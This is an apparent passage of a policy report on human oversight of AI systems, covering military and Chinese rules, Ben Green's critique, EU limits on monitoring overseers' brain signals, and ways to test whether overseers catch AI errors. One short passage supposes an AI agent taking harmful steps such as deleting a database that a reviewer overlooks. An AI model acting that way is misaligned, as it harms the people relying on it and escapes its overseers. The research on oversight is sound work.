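The same document lists brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) under consumption, as a technology to combine with AI in new products. Separate guidelines for the BCI industry, released that August, call for faster adoption in manufacturing, health care and consumption by 2027, and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030, according to China Daily's *China aims to achieve breakthroughs in brain-computer interface technology by 2027* (2025). The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also list BCIs among the future industries that should become new sources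 of growth.

Other Chinese documents do set rules on human control. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people refuse decisions made only by automated means if these greatly affect their rights, much as Article 22 does. The same year, a government committee issued non-binding ethical norms that call for AI to remain under human control at all times. China therefore pursues both aims, but it has not made hybrid intelligence, including brain-machine collaboration, a way of meeting the safety aim.

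### Human judgement over the use of force

The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement without a human in the loop, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects and attacks targets by itself. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use in the field, with exceptions that include some defences against fast or massed attacks. Much of the human judgement under the directive therefore comes before the weapon is launched, similar to setting an agent's goals and limits in advance. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to fit very different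 weapons, but that flexibility also makes a breach hard to prove.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Green's 2022 article examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all three approaches depend on people being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence mostly shows they cannot.

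He also argued that such rules legitimise flawed systems. Once an official is formally in charge, an agency can adopt an algorithm that is too unreliable or too controversial to decide alone, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the official when it fails. *State v. Loomis* (2016) fits this description. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. SCHUFA lost its case after making a similar argument about the lender's freedom.

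Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. An agency could not offer "a caseworker makes the final decision" as a safeguard unless it had evidence that caseworkers catch the algorithm's errors.

The first half of Green's argument has held up fairly well, though some overseers improve on the machine, as a tenth of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. His claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because it requires showing that agencies adopt systems they would have rejected if no overseer had been available. The support so far comes from examples.

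The criticism also applies less to the AI Act than it would to a law that relied on the overseer alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act has separate requirements for risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after these requirements are applied. Still, Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, which is the evidence Green wants first.

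While an agency collects the evidence that Green's rule requires, officials go on deciding without the algorithm, and they may make worse decisions than they would with it. A fair version of the rule would require comparing the proposed arrangement with present practice rather than with perfect decisions.

Defenders of oversight rules reply that someone must answer for a decision, but this is persuasive only if that person could have decided otherwise. An overseer without time or authority is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. Accountability also doesn't require a person to review every case. The official who approved the algorithm can answer for it, and had more power over the outcome than a clerk who processes hundreds of files a week.

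The case for appeals is better, because they change which decisions the reviewer sees. Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 loans and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 10% of the others do, the reviewer gets 125 cases, of which 30 are errors. Correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 among all the refusals, but by only about 3 to 1 among the appeals. A reviewer who is 10 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one would therefore make the decisions worse overall by checking all 1,000 cases, but would improve them by hearing only the appeals. Applicants can also supply facts that the algorithm never had.

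Appeals would still miss the 20 wrongly refused people who never complain, and nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the debate about oversight usually concentrates on the professional using the system, although it matters as much whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Green's objections to routine checking are much weaker against a right of this kind.

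The last reply is that a human can handle cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a benefits algorithm stops a woman's payments because she missed an appointment, when a flood had closed the road. An official who knows about the flood can see that the rule should not apply. But people often miss rare errors, and a reviewer skimming hundreds of files may see only a missed appointment. The reviewer is far more likely to learn about the flood if the woman can explain what happened, so this argument, too, supports appeals more than it supports having an official approve every file.

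### May an employer read an overseer's brain signals?

Some proposed uses of brain signals in oversight may be illegal in the EU. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, and the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count EEG as biometric data. The guidelines are not binding, but they are the best available indication of how authorities will apply the ban.

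The Act treats fatigue, like pain, as a physical state and not an emotion. The guidelines allow systems that detect a pilot's or driver's tiredness to prevent accidents, and a system that detected a radiologist's tiredness and sent her fewer scans seems similar. But measuring only tiredness is difficult. The guidelines mention monitoring employees' boredom as a use of emotion recognition, and they prohibit schools from using such systems to infer students' interest and attention. A decoder that registers low engagement may not distinguish tiredness from boredom, so the hospital could be measuring a forbidden state along with a permitted one.

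It is harder to say whether the ban covers doubt. The Act's examples of emotions include surprise but not doubt or confidence, and an error-related potential shows that someone noticed a mistake, not how she felt about it. This suggests that a narrow error detector would be lawful. But the list of emotions is not exhaustive, and the Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* questions this reading because the ban mentions only emotions, while the Dutch data protection authority agrees with the Commission. If the Commission is right, a decoder that predicts whether an overseer is about to reject an output might also be illegal.

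The safety exception covers the protection of life and health, so a hospital could try to rely on it. A bank could not use it to monitor the people who check for fraud, because the guidelines exclude protecting property and preventing fraud. They also exclude general wellbeing, so a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains.

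Even the hospital would have to show an explicit need and use no more monitoring than was strictly necessary. That would be difficult on present evidence, since asking people how confident they are often works as well as EEG, and the hospital could limit working hours without monitoring anyone's brain. It also could not use the data for any other purpose, such as disciplining the radiologist for approving a scan that her brain responses suggested she doubted.

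Emotion recognition systems that are not banned count as high-risk. From December 2027, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one, and a person will have to oversee the system.

The GDPR applies as well. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because a worker may not feel free to refuse. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, and stressed the weak position of employees. But it treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when it is used to identify someone, so EEG that an employer uses to read a worker's state might not qualify on that ground. It could still qualify as health data.

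Laws that name neural data are newer and often give workers weaker protection. California has classed neural data as sensitive personal information since January 2025. Employees of covered businesses can ask their employers to limit its use, but the law does not cover most non-profit hospitals. Colorado added neural data to its privacy act in 2024, but the act excludes people acting as employees. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity, but the recommendation is not binding.

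## How can an organisation make human oversight work, and test that it does?

An organisation that relies on human overseers has to give them a job they can do, and then measure how well they do it. Researchers often skip the second step. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in its field. In the one directly relevant study it found, 10 expert reviewers accepted fake reports of cyber threats as often as real ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

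### Who watches what

Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where the work is done, from the oversight layer, which monitors it. In head-scan triage, the task layer contains the AI tool, the doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer has three parts.

| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
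| Who does it | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Compliance officers and regulators |
| What they watch | The scan, the tool's output and the patient's history | Alert rates, overrides and incident reports across many cases | Audits, reports of harm and negligence claims |
| When | On every case | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | At set intervals, and after a serious incident |
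| What they can do | Override the output or ask a colleague | Restrict, retrain or suspend the tool | Order retraining or withdraw certification |

Suppose the tool mistakes the traces of old surgery for fresh bleeding. The radiologist can correct each report, but the next patient who has had surgery will get the same false alarm. If she reports the pattern, the safety team can stop the tool's use on these patients. One person can both use the tool and oversee it in real time, but she can't see patterns in her colleagues' cases, so someone else has to do the systemic oversight.

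Some failures are invisible to the radiologist. If a fault stops scans from reaching the tool, she will see no warning and may assume the tool found nothing wrong. The screen should therefore mark those scans "not analysed", and the safety team should compare the number of scans sent with the number of results returned.

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and she notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she also needs authority, skill and an action she can take in the time available. A hospital can check most of this on paper. Gaube and colleagues turned this framework into a template and tried it in four fields. In hiring, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. Writing out the roles can expose such gaps, but the exercise did not measure whether doing so prevented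 harm.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can hide the tool's answer until the radiologist has recorded her own, so that it doesn't anchor her judgement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. The table shows their final accuracy on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the right answer is most certain.

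| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the AI's answer from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it would raise average accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases. The differences are small for a study of 19 people, so the break-even point is very uncertain, but earlier research found a similar trade-off. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which people who judged first relied less on wrong advice, but experts also relied less on advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were.

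The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers, although they had disagreed with the AI more than 1,000 times. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than the group that saw the AI's answers from the start. A hospital could therefore send disagreements to a second radiologist automatically, as the ScreenTrustCAD study sent them to a consensus meeting.

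The main drawback would be the time it takes from the second radiologist. Judging first added no noticeable time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, hiding the tool's answer works only if nothing else reveals it. If the tool has sorted the queue, a radiologist can guess that it flagged a possible bleed in the scan at the top.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also add a step that keeps people from accepting an AI's suggestion too quickly, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The forcing designs made people request the AI's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.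 Other participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, or had no AI. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell by roughly five points when the AI was right. Participants also found the designs more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

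Newer tests are less favourable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some had to do both. None of these prompts did significantly better than a plain "Proceed" button on accuracy or on the share of faulty drafts that people accepted. The assumptions prompt had the best simple average, but a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked it to lower accuracy than no prompt, so its effect is unclear. People who answered both prompts rated them more helpful than people who answered only one did, so staff satisfaction would be a poor guide to which prompt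 to use.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also describes five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that designers should make checking easier. Highlighting a suspected bleed makes a false alarm easier to check, but it helps little with missed bleeds, because the radiologist still has to read an unmarked scan in full.

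### Changing the overseer's job

Other measures change the reviewer's job more than what appears on the screen, and the evidence for most of them is indirect. In the pooled experiments, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. In a study by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked an AI's exam grading preferred to look where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline answers. They also enjoyed checking answers that were easy to grade, though this catches few errors. A hospital could send radiologists the kinds of scan that its AI tool handles badly, such as blurred ones. Nobody would then see errors in the remaining scans unless the hospital also checked a random sample of them.

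Telling overseers how their cases turned out looks promising in the pooled data, though the estimate is imprecise. Someone has to do the work of tracing each patient and linking the outcome to the original reading. Conspicuous mistakes are also much easier to trace than correct readings. If radiologists hear only about missed bleeds, they may start to report bleeds that aren't there, so the feedback should include a random sample of ordinary cases.

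Planting errors lets an organisation give overseers immediate feedback. Airport security systems already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then telling the screener about them. Planting errors also makes errors more common, so overseers should catch a larger share of them. But more suspicious overseers may also reject more correct outputs. A false "no bleed" planted on a real patient's scan is also dangerous if the software fails to withdraw it. Inserting an old scan from the archive avoids that danger.

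People in Anthropic's test of permission prompts caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, possibly because their attention faded. Rotating overseers so that each works a shorter session might prevent some of that decline. However, each change of overseer requires a handover, and the new person will not know the state of every case. Rotation therefore suits people who review separate cases better than people who watch a live system.

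Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve skill, but if radiologists practise on live patients, those patients lose any benefit the tool brings. Radiologists can practise on archived scans with known answers instead. At three minutes each, 50 scans a month would take a radiologist about two and a half hours, and the results would also show how accurate she is without AI.

### The test procedure

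The evidence for these measures is too mixed for a hospital to assume that any of them will work with its own tool and staff. It can find out as follows:

1. Collect cases with known answers that resemble ordinary work and that the developers did not use to train the AI.
2. Measure the accuracy of the AI alone.
3. Have the overseers judge the same cases without the AI and with it, at their usual pace and on their usual screens.
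4. Plant known errors among the AI's outputs.
5. Estimate the catch rate and the false override rate.
6. Weigh each kind of error by the harm it does.
7. Repeat the test after each update to the AI.

The first step, establishing the correct answers, can be hard. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, 10 to 13 radiologists labelled each X-ray but agreed only weakly. Later scans or the patient's recovery give a better answer where they are available.

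In the third step, it is better for half of the overseers to start with the AI and half without it, with several weeks between rounds. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had people finish every case alone first, because stating an answer just before seeing the AI's might make them less willing to follow it. But practice could then improve their results in the second round. As *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains, a record of people's own answers also shows how well the best possible combination of person and AI would have done. If that is no better than the AI alone, redesigning the screen won't help.

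The hospital needs both rates because accuracy can stay about the same even when people's behaviour changes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports joint accuracies of 65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9% for three versions of a decision aid. Yet people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when the aid also displayed predicted outcomes.

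### A worked example

Suppose the head-scan tool is 98% accurate. In a test, the overseers catch 50 of 100 planted errors and wrongly change 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, so the catch rate is 50% and the false override rate is 1%. The change in accuracy is

0.02 × 0.50 − 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0100 − 0.0098 = 0.0002,

or 0.02 percentage points. In 10,000 scans, the overseers would fix 100 errors and spoil 98 correct answers.

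The test is too small to show whether this tiny gain is real. Ten false overrides in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. At a true rate of 0.4%, the overseers would spoil 39 answers in 10,000 scans, for a net gain of 61, but at 1.6% they would spoil 157, for a net loss of 57. The table shows how the interval for the change in accuracy would narrow if larger tests found the same two rates.

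| Correct outputs | Planted errors | Change in accuracy, 95% interval (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | −0.62 to +0.66 |
| 10,000 | 500 | −0.19 to +0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | About 0 to +0.04 |

Distinguishing the gain from zero would take about a million correct outputs, and a gain of two scans in 10,000 wouldn't justify the expense. The hospital should instead decide in advance how large an effect would change its decision. If that threshold is a quarter of a percentage point, the test in the middle row is large enough to rule out an effect of that size in either direction, and would take 525 hours of reading at three minutes per scan. About 90% of the variance in the small test comes from the false override rate, so adding correct outputs would reduce it far more than adding planted errors.

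The intervals also assume that the cases are independent. If one radiologist made six of the 10 false overrides, the hospital has learned more about her than about the department.

The hospital can measure the net effect with less expert work by auditing the overrides in ordinary work. With the same rates, overseers would change about 198 outputs in 10,000 scans. Experts need to find the right answer only for those 198, because the overseers left the rest unchanged. The number of answers the overseers fixed, minus the number they spoiled, gives the change in accuracy, with a margin of about 0.28 percentage points either way. The experts should not know which answer came from the AI. An audit of overrides can't reveal the errors that overseers missed, so the hospital still needs planted errors to estimate the catch rate. It also fails where nobody can learn the right answer, as when a judge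 detains a defendant and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

Weighing errors by the harm they cause may show whether oversight is worthwhile when accuracy alone cannot. Suppose a needless second scan counts as one unit of harm and a missed bleed as 20. If all 100 fixes are missed bleeds and all 98 spoiled answers lead to needless scans, the benefit is 2,000 units and the harm 98. In that case, the overseers would still be well worth having if their true catch rate were 40% and their false override rate 1.6%. But if the fixes only remove false alarms and the spoiled answers dismiss real bleeds, the benefit is 100 units and the harm 1,960. Real results will fall between these extremes, so testers have to record which kind of error each override fixed or caused.

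### The limits of planted errors

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately, and the researchers had to delete information from the papers too. A hospital that plants errors to test its human reviewers faces the same problem. Its best source of test cases is the AI tool's own past errors, such as missed bleeds that were found on a second scan, but these don't include the errors nobody found.

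The gap is wider with AI agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers cannot list every sequence of actions an agent might take, or every way it might fail. A reviewer who refuses a planted command to delete a database may still overlook a harmful series of ordinary-looking steps.

A test full of errors also makes people more alert than they will be at work. With 100 planted errors among 1,000 correct outputs, the tool is wrong in 9% of the test cases, compared with 2% in practice. At work, the overseers would probably catch fewer errors but override fewer correct outputs, so it is hard to predict whether they would do better or worse overall. Planting one error per 100 outputs during ordinary work would raise the error rate only from 2% to about 3%. But collecting 500 planted errors would take 50,000 outputs, so hospitals with the same tool may need to pool their results.

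By then, the developer may have updated the AI. Suppose the new version is 99% accurate and the overseers' two rates stay the same. In 10,000 scans they would fix 50 errors and spoil 99 correct answers, lowering accuracy to 98.5%, even though they made almost no difference to the old version's accuracy. The new version may also make different mistakes, so the hospital can't simply reuse the old planted errors.

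### Keep, redesign, remove or withhold

The hospital should first compare harm to patients under the best arrangement it has tested with harm under its present practice. If radiologists do better without the tool, the hospital should withhold it. A finding that overseers catch few errors does not justify letting the AI decide alone, especially if the hospital approved the tool only because someone would be checking it.

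The hospital should keep the overseers if they reduce harm enough to justify their time. If it keeps a check for accountability even though the check does not reduce harm, it should stop presenting that check as a safety measure.

When the check performs poorly, the results can suggest what to redesign. If radiologists spot certain bleeds alone but miss them with the tool, its answer is probably misleading them, and judging the scan before seeing that answer may help. If they miss those bleeds either way, they need more information, or the hospital needs a different reviewer. If the main problem is false overrides, the hospital could require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a suspected bleed. Each change needs a new test, because a measure that raises the catch rate can also raise the false override rate.

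An organisation can reasonably remove the human step if the law allows it, the AI alone does acceptably little harm, and a redesigned human check still doesn't reduce that harm. An organisation that removes the radiologist's check on each case still needs systemic and compliance oversight, including someone who audits a sample of outputs and can suspend the tool.

If the test is inconclusive, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. A hospital might reasonably keep the check if removing it could mean more missed bleeds and keeping it risks only some needless scans. The hospital should also set a date and a sample size for the next decision, because otherwise an unproven check could stay in place for years.
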